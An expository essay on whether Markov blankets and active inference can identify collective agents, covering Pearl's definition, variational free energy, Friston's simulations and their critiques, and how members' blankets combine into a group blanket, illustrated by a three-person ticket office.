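# Markov blankets and active inference as criteria for collective agents

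## What a Markov blanket is, and what active inference adds

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that says perception and action both serve to minimise variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable an agent's observations are under its model of the world. The theory is part of a larger framework, the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed over about twenty years. According to the principle, anything that maintains a boundary over time can be described as minimising variational free energy. The boundary is a statistical one called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside.

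None of this refers to brains, or even living things, so proponents apply it at many scales. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) write in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* that an agent in this sense could consist of smaller agents and also be part of a larger one. That raises the question of when several interacting agents make up one further agent. A collective agent is a group that has perceptions, goals and actions of its own, in addition to those of its members. This is different from collective intelligence, which Kaufmann and colleagues define by performance. A group has collective intelligence if it acts in ways that seem intelligent and that its members' intelligence cannot explain. For example, when a hundred people guess the number of sweets in a jar and their average beats nearly all the individual guesses, they perform well as a group without having a goal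 as a group. A quarrelsome committee, on the other hand, may have goals of its own and perform badly.

A test for collective agents must give the right answer in clear cases. It should count the cells of a dog as a collective agent, and it should exclude the passengers on a railway platform. The passengers affect one another, for example by stepping aside, but few people would credit the crowd with a goal. We must also be able to describe in advance some arrangement of interacting agents that would fail the test. This requirement is a problem for Markov blankets, because *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a defence of the framework, maintains that essentially all physical systems have them in the sense the theory needs. If so, the dog and the crowd both have one, and a test for blankets alone can't distinguish them.

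Whoever applies the test also must not build the answer into the setup. Kaufmann and colleagues criticise earlier simulations of groups for doing this. Some modellers gave the members an inborn disposition to take up specialised roles in a larger whole. Others placed them in a world containing only each other's signals, so a group agent was bound to appear.

### Pearl's definition and the rule for graphs

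The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for a practical purpose. A program that reasons about hundreds of uncertain variables cannot consult all of them whenever it estimates one, and a blanket is a set of variables that is enough to consult. Write s for the variables inside, x for those outside and b for the blanket. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(s, x | b) = p(s | b) p(x | b).

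Given b, s provides no further information about x, and x provides none about s. Inside and outside can still be strongly correlated, as long as b accounts for all of the correlation.

A directed graph makes blankets easy to find. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a "parent" to any "child" whose probability depends on it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use an example adapted from Pearl, a burglar alarm that reacts to movement and sometimes to a surge in the electricity supply. A burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause the movement, and a neighbour called Gloria telephones if she hears the alarm. Without a second neighbour whom they also include, the graph has six nodes:

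```
burglar  → movement ← cat
movement → alarm    ← surge
alarm    → Gloria's call
```

Under Pearl's rule, a node's blanket consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. The movement node's parents are the burglar and the cat, its child is the alarm, and the alarm's other parent is the surge. These four nodes form the blanket, which leaves out only Gloria's call. Her call is normally good evidence of movement, but only because it indicates that the alarm went off. Someone who already knows whether the alarm went off learns nothing more about movement from her call.

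The surge is the surprising member of the set, because surges and movement are unrelated until one knows whether the alarm sounded. Suppose that on some night, given what one knows of burglar and cat, movement and a surge each have a probability of 0.1, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.19, and once it has sounded, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that there was no surge raises this to 1, while learning that there was one lowers it to 0.1. So a boundary made of burglar, cat and alarm alone would omit information about movement that the surge provides.

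Conditional mutual information measures the size of such a leak. It is the information that two variables carry about each other once a third is known:

I(s; x | b) = E[log p(s, x | b) − log p(s | b) − log p(x | b)],

where E stands for the average over all the values that the variables can take, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. In the example the leaky boundary lets through about 0.14 bits, and adding the surge brings this to zero. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, use this quantity as their check on proposed blankets, because it is zero exactly when Pearl's condition holds.

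A group needs a blanket around several variables at once. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, prove that, under the local intersection assumption, pooling the blankets of the individual variables and removing those variables from the result gives a blanket for the whole set. For example, the alarm's blanket is movement, surge and Gloria's call, and the blanket of Gloria's call is just the alarm. Pooling the two and removing the alarm and the call leaves movement and surge, with burglar and cat outside. The alarm and the call therefore have a valid blanket as a pair, though the pair is clearly not an agent. Beck and Ramstead (2025), who work within the free energy framework, concede in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting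 subsystems".

The same pair also shows that blankets are not unique. Movement and surge are enough to shield the alarm and Gloria's call, but so are movement, surge and cat, which leave only the burglar outside. If we keep adding variables until none are left outside, the condition holds trivially. Pearl calls a blanket a Markov boundary if removing any member would break the independence. Some writers don't keep to this distinction (Beck and Ramstead state that they use the two terms interchangeably), but it matters a good deal for a test of groups, because an investigator who is free to add variables to the blanket can find one around almost anything. Finding that a particular small set of variables shields the group is a much stronger result.

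The graph rule applies to graphs in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, but two people in conversation already form a loop. Aguilera and colleagues show that feedback can produce dependencies across a boundary even where no arrow joins the inside to the outside. Establishing a blanket around a set of interacting agents therefore requires checking the probabilities themselves, not just a diagram of who talks to whom.

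### Internal, external, sensory and active states

The free energy principle adds a direction of influence, which Pearl's blanket lacks, by splitting the blanket into sensory and active states. Sensory states carry outside influence in, and active states carry inside influence out. Together with the internal and external states, they divide the whole system into four parts. In Kaufmann and colleagues' formulation, sensory states influence internal states but not vice versa, and active states influence external states but not vice versa.

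Suppose a person at the kerb is looking out for a bus. The street is external, the activity of the retina is sensory, the state of the muscles that turn the eyes is active, and the rest of the brain is internal. If the blanket holds, someone who knows the retina and the eye muscles would learn nothing more about the street by examining the brain. This is false if they know only the blanket's present state, because the brain may hold a memory of a bus that passed ten seconds ago, while the retina holds no trace of it. The claim is more plausible if they know the blanket's whole history, including what the retina registered ten seconds ago. A blanket that works given only the boundary's present state is called a state blanket, and one that works given its history is called a path blanket. Beck and Ramstead build their method on path blankets and warn that a system with one kind will not generally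 have the other.

The division also leaves open which side is the agent. If we swap "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active", every condition above still holds. Beck and Ramstead note the same symmetry in their equations, where the statistics of the blanket describe how the environment responds to the agent as fully as how the agent responds to the environment. A blanket around a team is therefore also a blanket around everything outside the team. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) treats several agents as one by forming the group's blanket from the members' outward-facing sensory and active states, and this blanket has the same symmetry. Identifying the inside as the agent requires something beyond the blanket, which in this framework is reading the internal states as beliefs.

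### Generative models and variational free energy

A "belief" here is a probability distribution over external states, and having one doesn't imply awareness. Internal states encode this distribution roughly as the height of a mercury column encodes temperature. It is a further assumption that physical states encode such a distribution at all. De Vries, who is sympathetic to the framework, calls this an interpretive step "not forced by the dynamics themselves", and the argument for taking it is part of the physics of the free energy principle. The matter is simpler for an artificial agent because an engineer can build the beliefs in.

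Active inference measures beliefs against a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes and actions produce observations. For a hidden cause x and an observation o, the model is p(o, x) = p(o | x) p(x). The likelihood, p(o | x), is the probability of the observation given each cause, and the prior, p(x), is the probability of each cause before any observation. Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior, p(x | o) = p(o, x) / p(o), which describes the beliefs one ought to hold after seeing o.

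The difficulty is the denominator. To get p(o) one must add up p(o, x) over every possible combination of causes, and de Vries notes that a small model with 80 unknown parameters, each with ten possible values, already calls for a sum of 10^80 terms. The way round this is to start with some convenient distribution q(x) and improve it step by step, using a score that does not contain p(o). Variational free energy is that score:

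F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)],

where E_q is the average over causes, weighted by the beliefs q. A little algebra turns it into

F = D[q(x), p(x | o)] − ln p(o).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The second term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the model gives an observation a low probability. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* uses the example of an elephant in an office. F is therefore never less than the surprise, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior.

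Heins, in *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models*, a page of documentation for the Python library pymdp, works through the smallest possible case. There are two hidden causes, each with prior probability 0.5. An observation arrives that has probability 0.8 under the first cause and 0.2 under the second. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.4 and 0.1, so p(o) is 0.5 and the exact posterior is (0.8, 0.2). Now score two sets of beliefs:

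- Beliefs left at the prior, (0.5, 0.5): F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.92.
- Beliefs equal to the exact posterior, (0.8, 0.2): F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69.

The second figure is exactly −ln 0.5, the surprise, and no beliefs can score lower. Overconfidence also raises F. Complete certainty in the first cause, the likelier one, gives F = ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, which in this example is exactly the same as ignoring the evidence and keeping the flat beliefs. Heins then starts from the flat beliefs and runs 40 iterations of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction lowers F, and arrives at (0.8, 0.2).

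### Acting on expected free energy

Better beliefs can lower F only as far as the surprise, which is 0.69 in the example. Lowering it further requires a different model or a less surprising observation, and the example's model makes both possible observations equally probable. If the prior for the first cause were 0.9 instead, the two observations would have probabilities 0.74 and 0.26, with surprises of about 0.30 and 1.35. An agent with this model can lower its free energy by going where it will meet the first observation.

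In active inference, a preference is a prior belief about the states the agent will find itself in, and the agent acts to make that belief come true. For example, an animal whose model gives a high probability to having a warm body will move into the sun when it is cold. The theory has no separate store of rewards or desires.

Planning needs one more step, since future observations have not arrived and the agent can only average over those it predicts. The result is the expected free energy G of a policy u, a policy being a sequence of future actions. In de Vries's version,

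G(u) = E[ln q(x | u) − ln p̂(x)] + E[−ln q(o | x)],

where every q is a prediction on the assumption that the agent follows the policy, E averages over those predictions, and p̂(x) is the preference prior. The first term is risk, the distance between the states that the policy will probably bring about and the states the agent prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the state. The lower G is, the more probable the policy, in proportion to e^(−G). (In de Vries's full formula two further costs count against policies that depart from what the agent has learned and from its habits.)

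Suppose someone in a dark hallway doesn't know whether the front door is locked. They prefer it locked, expressed as a prior of 0.9 for locked and 0.1 for unlocked. If they glance at the bolt in the dark, they read its position correctly 80% of the time. Turning the stiff key leaves the door locked with probability 0.9. With the light on, they can see the bolt clearly.

| Policy | Door locked / unlocked | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of policy |
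|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the dark | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Turn the key in the dark | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Switch on the light | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Turning the key and switching on the light score almost equally, the first because it brings about what the person prefers and the second because it makes for a clear observation. Much of the theory's appeal is that it measures goals and information on the same scale. *Federated inference and belief sharing* lists expected utility, the standard measure in economics, among the special cases of expected free energy. De Vries sees an advantage over standard reinforcement learning, in which the objective is typically a reward attached to states and ignores how uncertain the agent is about them. He argues this from theory and offers no benchmark comparisons.

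The preference prior, p̂, is also the weak point in using active inference to help decide what counts as an agent, because the formula doesn't fix its value. If p̂ is 0.5 for locked and 0.5 for unlocked, waiting in the dark is a better policy than turning the key, because its G is lower (0.50 against 0.87). Among policies of equal ambiguity, an observer can make any one optimal by setting p̂ to the distribution of states it leads to. An observer could likewise watch what the passengers on a platform do and record the result as the crowd's preference, and the crowd would then count as having pursued its goal perfectly whatever it did. The attribution can fail only if the observer determines the group's preferences from other evidence, such as its behaviour on earlier occasions, and then checks whether they predict what it does next.

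## How the free energy principle gets from a boundary to an agent

An active inference agent built by an engineer has a generative model and preferences because the engineer put them there. Nobody wrote a generative model for a cell or a committee, but the free energy principle is used to argue that we can still describe such things as holding beliefs and acting on those beliefs. The argument assumes noisy motion, a steady state and a Markov blanket, which de Vries labels F1, F2 and F3.

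Four metal blocks in a row make the steps easy to follow. Each block touches the next. The two end blocks lose heat to the room, the two middle ones are insulated from it, and all four receive small random jolts of heat. Measure each temperature as a difference from room temperature, and name the blocks from left to right x (external), y (sensory), u (active) and s (internal). In suitable units the temperatures change like this:

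```
dx/dt = y/2 − x        + noise
dy/dt = (x + u)/2 − y  + noise
du/dt = (y + s)/2 − u  + noise
ds/dt = u/2 − s        + noise
```

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) constructed these equations as a counterexample in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. The blocks are only a way to picture the equations.

### From noisy motion to more probable states

According to F1, the states of the system and its surroundings together, written z, follow a Langevin equation, which adds random noise to a deterministic flow:

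ż = f(z) + ω, with ω ~ N(0, 2Γ).

Here ż is the rate of change of z, f is the flow, and ω is Gaussian noise whose strength is Γ. The noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise, so the past can affect the future only through the present state. The blocks satisfy this condition easily, but a group of people satisfies it only if z includes what they remember.

F2 adds a steady state, a probability density p(z) that stays the same while the states themselves keep changing. For the blocks it is

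log p = constant − ½(x² + y² + u² + s² − xy − yu − us),

which makes extreme temperatures rare and similar temperatures in neighbouring blocks common. De Vries requires a steady state away from thermodynamic equilibrium, because living things consume energy to keep their form. The blocks reach an ordinary equilibrium, but the formulas below cover both cases. F2 is a demanding assumption for groups, since a committee that is growing or about to dissolve has a steady state at most over some shorter period.

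F1 and F2 together allow a standard rewriting of the flow, the Helmholtz decomposition:

f(z) = (Γ + Q)∇ log p(z).

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope, so ∇ log p points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. The Γ part of the flow climbs towards more probable states, while the Q part (the "solenoidal" flow) circulates among equally probable ones. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, compares the combination to walking up a winding mountain path. For the blocks, Q is zero and the slope of log p in the direction of s is u/2 − s, which equals the flow in the last of the four equations, as the formula requires.

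None of this implies that the system is striving. The density p describes where the flow and the noise leave the system in the long run, so we should expect the flow to lead towards states where p is high, as it does for a marble in a shaken bowl.

F3 is the blanket, x ⊥ s | (y, u), where ⊥ stands for independence. The blocks have this property, because no term in log p multiplies x by s. De Vries then averages over the external states and keeps the climbing part of the flow, which gives

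ṡ ∝ ∇_s log p(y, u, s) and u̇ ∝ ∇_u log p(y, u, s).

Internal and active states therefore move in ways that reduce −log p(y, u, s), which de Vries calls surprisal. The surprise in the last section has the same form, but its p came from a model that an agent holds. Here p is the long-run frequency with which the system visits each state, so "surprising" just means rare. De Vries describes these two equations as the core mathematical result of the principle, and the physical part of the argument ends with them.

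### The step from flow to belief

To give the system beliefs, someone assigns each internal state s a probability distribution over external states, s ↦ q(x | s), such as a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on s. The motivation is that external states affect internal ones through sensory states, so internal states come to carry information about the outside. For example, a warm inner block is a sign of a warm outer block. The best estimate of x from s alone is s/4, with a variance of 1.5, and it seems natural to call that estimate the inner block's belief.

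Natural or not, it is a choice, and this is the step that de Vries says the dynamics do not force. He adds that the map is not unique, since different maps correspond to different schemes of inference. Once a map is in place, the variational free energy is

F = D[q(x | s), p(x | y, u)] − log p(y, u).

This formula has the same form as before, with the blanket states as the observation and the steady-state density as the generative model. So in this framework, a cell's model of its world means the joint statistics of the cell and its surroundings. The formula does not require the cell to contain a separate component that stores these statistics. De Vries holds that the flow of internal states is equivalent to minimising F. The main technical dispute about the principle is whether this equivalence holds, and for which maps.

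### Friston's simulated soup

Friston stated the equivalence in its boldest form. His "free energy lemma" covers any system that has a blanket and is ergodic, meaning that its averages settle down over a long enough time. According to the lemma, the slope of a free energy built on q(x | s) gives the flow of internal and active states, and this flow makes q equal to the exact posterior. (The second term of his free energy is −log p(y, u, s), whereas de Vries uses −log p(y, u).) Friston concluded that lifelike self-organisation is an inevitable property of such systems, gave what he called a heuristic proof, and illustrated it with a simulation.

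The simulation contained 128 particles that stood for large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" quantities that followed the Lorenz equations, a textbook example of chaos. A particle's electrochemical state responded to the average state of the particles within one unit of distance. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their electrochemical states matched, and a force pulled all of them towards the centre. Friston also prevented a random third of the particles from influencing the electrochemical states of others.

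After 2048 simulated seconds, Friston looked for a Markov blanket. He recorded which particles had come close enough to interact at any time in the last 256 seconds, then scored each particle by how strongly it belonged to the most interconnected cluster. The eight highest scorers became the internal particles, and Pearl's rule gave the blanket around them. He classed blanket particles that external particles could influence as sensory and the rest as active. This put 38 particles in the blanket and left 82 outside. Friston chose the number eight himself, so the scoring would have produced eight internal particles from any soup. The blanket is also defined by which particles could influence which, and that alone does not guarantee that the internal and external particles are independent given the blanket.

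To test for something like perception, Friston condensed the electrochemical activity of the internal particles over the last 512 seconds into 32 patterns and used them to predict the movement of each external particle. As a control, he reversed the external movements in time, which destroys any real connection with the internal particles but keeps each external particle's own rhythm. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than the best case in the control, a result to which he gives a p-value of 0.00052. The most predictable particle was the farthest away.

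The analysis is decent evidence that the inside and outside were correlated across the boundary. It isn't evidence of beliefs, because it used neither a distribution q nor a free energy. Friston compares the effect to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny movements of the beam that held them. One clock's swing predicts the other's, but hardly anyone would say that one clock perceives the other. He also acknowledges that the internal particles might be causing the external events they predict.

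In a last set of runs, Friston stopped the sensory, active or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The intact cluster held together for 512 seconds, while each damaged cluster broke up. He took this as a sign of self-maintenance, but the force law alone may explain it. Attraction between particles depends on matching electrochemical states, so particles whose states no longer match would tend to drift apart.

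### Steps that do not follow

Biehl and colleagues divide Friston's argument into six steps and test them on systems like the four blocks, which are simple enough for everything to be calculated exactly. They conclude that three of the six steps fail.

One problem is that the blanket has been defined in two ways. In Friston's 2013 paper, external states do not directly influence active or internal states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory or external states. Later papers, like F3, require internal and external states to be independent given the blanket in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues show that neither definition implies the other. In one of their systems, every influence the first definition permits between different variables has strength −2/3, and internal and external states still share about 0.017 bits of information given the blanket, where the second definition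 requires zero. In another system, internal and external states influence each other directly, but the strengths are tuned so that the effects cancel and the states are independent given the blanket.

Even when both definitions hold, the solenoidal part of the flow can make the motion of internal states depend on the slopes of log p in the sensory and active directions, as well as in the internal direction. Friston's derivation left out these cross terms, and Biehl and colleagues give a system in which they are not zero.

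The lemma fails in a simple system of four variables that all decay to zero with noise, where the only link is that the active variable u pushes the external variable x with strength ½. The correct belief about x then has a mean of u/4, but q(x | s) can depend only on s, which is connected to nothing in this system. The slope of F can match the motion of u only if the divergence between q and the correct belief stays constant as u changes, and no choice of q makes it constant. Although this agent acts on the world and senses nothing, Friston's lemma was about any system with a blanket, and this system has one by both definitions.

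In the blocks example, a suitable q exists but can be a wrong belief about the outer block. The correct belief has mean y/2 and variance 1. Biehl and colleagues pick a q with variance 1 and a fixed mean that ignores s. If that mean is 10, the divergence is ½(10 − y/2)². This contains neither u nor s, so adding it to −log p(y, u, s) doesn't change the slopes in u and s. The resulting free energy describes the motion of the inner two blocks perfectly, while the "belief" stays at 10 whatever happens outside. When the sensory block is at room temperature, the divergence is 50, and choosing a different mean can make it arbitrarily large.

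The sensible belief, with mean s/4, does worse on this criterion. Its divergence changes with s, so a block that descended the free energy would be subject to an extra pull of (y/2 − s/4)/4, which the actual block is not. A flow can therefore be written as a descent on free energy even if the beliefs in the formula don't track anything. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether a repair is possible, and they exempt work that assumes from the start an agent that minimises free energy, as engineers do.

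### What the reply gave up

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) reply in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. Their defence depends on a narrower version of the principle.

Friston and colleagues restrict the systems that the free energy principle covers. The principle now applies only where both the wiring condition and the independence condition hold, and where the independence comes from sparse coupling, in which no state is influenced by all the others. Independence that results from fine-tuned cancellation doesn't count. They also assume that, given the remaining states, active states are independent of external states and sensory states are independent of internal states. They rule out solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the sensory and external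 states on the other. This excludes an agent that acts without sensing. Friston and colleagues concede that the early papers had not made the restriction to sparse coupling explicit.

Friston and colleagues also change which states carry the beliefs, from the internal states at a given moment to the average internal states for each state of the blanket. They admit that the 2013 paper failed to specify this. The inference therefore appears only on average, as when neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. Biehl and colleagues had already noticed this change in papers after 2013. They pointed out that an average that depends only on the blanket cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does, so it is unclear why the internal states, and not the blanket, should count as holding the belief.

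The blocks satisfy all the narrowed conditions on coupling, but no map exists from their average internal states to correct beliefs. Given the blanket, the average temperature of the inner block is u/2, while the correct belief about the outer block depends only on y. Two blanket states with the same u and different y therefore have the same average internal state but require different beliefs. A defender would have to add a condition that excludes the blocks or accept approximate beliefs.

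Friston and colleagues grant that the divergence between q and the posterior can be arbitrarily large. They argue that its size doesn't matter as long as it is roughly the same everywhere, because a constant has no slope and leaves the motion unchanged, but they accept that nothing guarantees this constancy. Another option they offer is to stipulate that q equals the posterior. The inference is then exact, but nobody can specify how the internal states encode it. They summarise the principle as a claim that we can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", rather than a claim that it minimises variational free energy.

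The reply about size is right about motion. It is much less convincing for deciding whether something perceives its surroundings, because a belief that is always wrong by the same large amount would pass the test.

A later exchange also partly concerned averages and most likely states. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss an ambiguity that critics had found in how earlier papers described the flow of a system's mode, its most probable state. They argue that the same critics misinterpreted the slopes and minima of free energy.

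### "As if" beliefs and literal beliefs

Most of the dispute matters less to someone who does not take the beliefs literally. *On Bayesian Mechanics* applies the principle to systems that "look as if" they estimate the causes of their sensory states. Their beliefs have no content that could be true or false in the ordinary sense. The principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing, and its proponents write that it is not a metaphysical statement about what things "really are".

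Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a mercury thermometer. They treat the air temperature as the external state, the bulb temperature as the sensory state, the volume of the mercury as the active state and the height of the column as the internal state. We can say that the mercury responds to heat or that the thermometer infers the air temperature. Both descriptions fit the same physical process, so observing the thermometer could never favour one over the other. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports Friston's view that the free energy principle is a mathematical construct for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Experiments could, however, refute active inference as a theory of particular processes in brains.

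*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that the free energy principle is conceptually independent of Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference. On this view, the coupling between an organism and its environment is enough to explain how the principle applies to the organism, without appeal to inference.

Other writers treat at least the boundary as real. *Multiscale integration* describes the blanket as an "existential boundary" that separates a thing from what it is not, and identifies a cell's blanket as its outer membrane. If the beliefs are also taken literally, internal states represent the outside world.

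In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) look for a middle position they call "organism-centered fictionalism". They treat representations as useful fictions, but argue that the formalism assigns real content to an organism's internal states. They also list what an account of representation should provide, including room for error and a principled way to assign each state a definite content. Responding to something is not enough to represent it, since skin darkens in the sun but doesn't represent the sun.

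Their requirement that internal states have definite content is hard to reconcile with de Vries's point that the map from internal states to beliefs is not unique. If several maps fit the same dynamics, the dynamics alone cannot determine what an internal state is about. Other evidence, such as how an animal uses the state to guide its behavior, might determine this, but then that evidence supports the literal reading and the blanket adds little support.

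The two readings differ most over goals. Friston and colleagues write of "goal states encoded by the steady-state density", which makes a system's goals the conditions in which it is usually found. A football club that has lost most of its matches for decades has a steady state of losing, so on this definition its goal is to lose. As shorthand for what the club tends to do, that is odd but harmless, and it may even help to predict next season's results, but it does not describe what the club is trying to do. In the literal sense, the club wants to win and keeps failing, as its hiring and the changes it makes after defeats show. Long-run frequencies cannot define a goal of this kind, because a system cannot persistently fail to be in the states it usually occupies.

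The literal reading is easiest to defend for agents that someone has designed. Friston and colleagues see the principle's practical value in this kind of design. In their example, someone who wants to build a thermometer starts from a generative model and makes something that descends the model's free energy. In a software agent built this way, q is a set of numbers in memory that a programmer can read and check for accuracy. But in a group of such agents, each member's beliefs are stored in its own memory. Unless someone has also programmed a model for the whole group, a group belief exists only once an observer has chosen a map.

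## How the blankets of members combine into the blanket of a group

A group needs its own Markov blanket to have beliefs in the sense of the free energy principle, because each member's blanket only separates that member from everyone else. Proponents argue that members' blankets can combine into a group blanket, a Markov blanket around several agents that each have their own, and that this happens at every level of living nature.

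### From cells to social groups

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) start from a hierarchy in which cells form tissues, tissues form organs, organs form organisms, and organisms live in social systems and ecosystems. They claim that everything in this hierarchy has a Markov blanket, so an organism consists of blankets inside blankets.

Their main reason for thinking that each individual has a blanket, and likewise each organ within a body, is that we can tell them apart, but being able to tell things apart doesn't show that each has a blanket. For example, anyone can tell the northern half of a city from the southern half, but people deep inside one half telephone people deep inside the other, and nothing along the dividing line accounts for what the callers know about each other.

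Kirchhoff and colleagues add the stricter requirement that the behaviour of the whole must feed back on its members before we can speak of a group blanket. The members' fast interactions produce a slower overall pattern, which then constrains what the members do. An audience whose applause falls into a common rhythm seems to meet this requirement, since everyone contributes to the rhythm and then claps in time with it, but few people would call the audience an agent for that reason.

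They also argue that a blanket can extend beyond the skin. The water boatman, an insect, traps an air bubble in the hairs on its abdomen and breathes from it underwater. They count the bubble as part of the insect's blanket because the insect could not minimise free energy without it. By this argument, the oxygen in the pond would also belong to the blanket, since it refills the bubble. The same reasoning could extend a human group's blanket to include its tools and building, which gives an investigator even more freedom in drawing the boundary.

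Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that nested blankets form by themselves. For that they refer to a set of simulations.

### Sixteen simulated cells

The simulations in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) had sixteen cells on a plane. All the cells had the same generative model, in which a cell is one of three types: internal, active or sensory. At the start, no cell had information about its own type. Each cell could move and release three chemical signals. It sensed its own signals and those of the other cells, which weakened exponentially with distance.

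The shared model specified what a cell of each type should release and what it should sense from others:

| Type of cell | Releases | Expects to sense signals from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | signal 1 | internal and active cells |
| Active | signal 2 | all three types |
| Sensory | signal 3 | active and sensory cells |

This rules out only contact between internal and sensory cells. Each cell lowered its free energy, which here means reducing the gap between the signals it predicted and those it sensed. It could do this by revising its belief about its type, changing what it released or moving. For example, a cell that believed it was probably sensory but detected an internal cell nearby could either move away or revise its belief and become an active cell.

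The cells settled into layers, with internal cells in the centre, active cells around them and sensory cells on the rim. Palacios and colleagues had not specified the number or position of each type of cell, so it is fair to call the layers emergent. But swapping the words "internal" and "sensory" in the table leaves the rules unchanged, so a sensory core with an internal rim would have fit the cells' beliefs equally well.

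A second simulation had 256 cells in sixteen groups of sixteen. Each cell also had beliefs about the role of its group among the other groups, with the same three options. To save computation, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. A group's signal was the average of what its cells released. In the run they report, the cells quickly settled on their own roles but took much longer to agree that their group's role was active, and at least one was unsure until the last step.

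The simulations show that agents with suitable beliefs can arrange themselves in the pattern of a blanket. Palacios and colleagues state that they explicitly wrote a Markov blanket into those beliefs, and they do not claim that every collection of interacting systems would organise itself this way. Random variation in the starting positions did not affect the result, but cells that started too far from the final arrangement could fail to form a bounded structure.

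Both criticisms that Kaufmann and colleagues make of earlier group simulations apply here. The cells had an inborn disposition to take up roles in a larger whole, and their world contained nothing except each other. The second problem is more serious for a test of group blankets, because with no external states, the inside is independent of the outside whatever the cells do. The "sensory" cells on the rim also have nothing to sense beyond the group.

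Palacios and colleagues also suggest that a blanket around the whole distinguishes a multicellular organism from a culture of cells. They did not simulate a culture for comparison, and a clump of cells in a dish also has cells in the middle and at the surface.

In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) did expose groups of simulated agents with a shared generative model to a set of external stimuli. They found that they could recover information about the stimuli from the group's activity. This is better evidence that a group can carry information about its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the group uses the information, because it was the researchers who recovered it.

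### Joining the members' boundaries

De Vries gives a general recipe for a group blanket, which does not require the members to share a model. Each member i has sensory states y_i, active states u_i, internal states s_i and external states x_i. He splits all of these except the internal states into an outward-facing part, which connects the member with the world beyond the group, and an inward-facing part, which connects it with other members. He then sorts the parts as follows:

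```
group sensory states  = every member's y^out
group active states   = every member's u^out
group external states = every member's x^out
group internal states = every member's s, y^in, u^in and x^in
```

The outward-facing parts of the members' boundaries become the boundary of the group, and the inward-facing parts become internal to it. The medium through which the members reach each other, x^in, also becomes internal to the group, even though it is outside every member. An example is the air that carries their voices.

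De Vries states three conditions under which we can describe the result as an active inference agent:

- **E1, coupling through boundaries.** Members influence each other only along the chain s_i → u_i^in → x_i^in ↔ x_j^in → y_j^in → s_j. No member's internal states act directly on another's.
- **E2, separation of timescales.** Inference within each member runs faster than the influence of members on each other. Averages can then stand in for each member's rapid fluctuations, which leaves a simpler description in terms of slow group variables.
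- **E3, a collective steady state.** The group and its surroundings together have a probability density that stays the same over time.

If all three hold, the argument that led from a boundary to an agent also applies to the group. The larger agent then needs no new principle, which De Vries sees as an advantage because engineers could build large systems out of small ones with the same methods.

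### A ticket office with three people

Suppose a small coach company has three employees. Anna sells tickets at a desk, Ben sells them by telephone, and Chloe keeps the seating plan in a back room, where she never meets customers. They communicate only by notes. Anna and Chloe share one tray for their notes, and Ben and Chloe share another. With the initials A, B and C for the three people, the office has 17 variables:

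| Variables | What they are | Role for the member | Role for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_A^out | customers at the desk | external | external |
| x_B^out | customers on the telephone | external | external |
| y_A^out | what Anna sees and hears of customers | sensory | sensory |
| y_B^out | what Ben hears from callers | sensory | sensory |
| u_A^out | what Anna says and does to customers | active | active |
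| u_B^out | what Ben says to callers | active | active |
| y_A^in, y_B^in, y_C^in | each person's reading of notes | sensory | internal |
| u_A^in, u_B^in, u_C^in | each person's writing of notes | active | internal |
| x_AC^in, x_BC^in | the notes in the two trays | external | internal |
| s_A, s_B, s_C | what each person knows and intends | internal | internal |

The group blanket has only four variables, all of which belong to Anna and Ben. Of the other variables, two are external and eleven are internal, including all of Chloe's.

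Suppose a customer at the desk buys the last two seats for Friday. Anna writes a note. Chloe reads it, marks the coach as full and writes to Ben, who tells the next caller that Friday is sold out. The purchase affects the group through Anna's eyes and ears, and the group affects the caller through Ben's voice. Every step in between is internal to the group.

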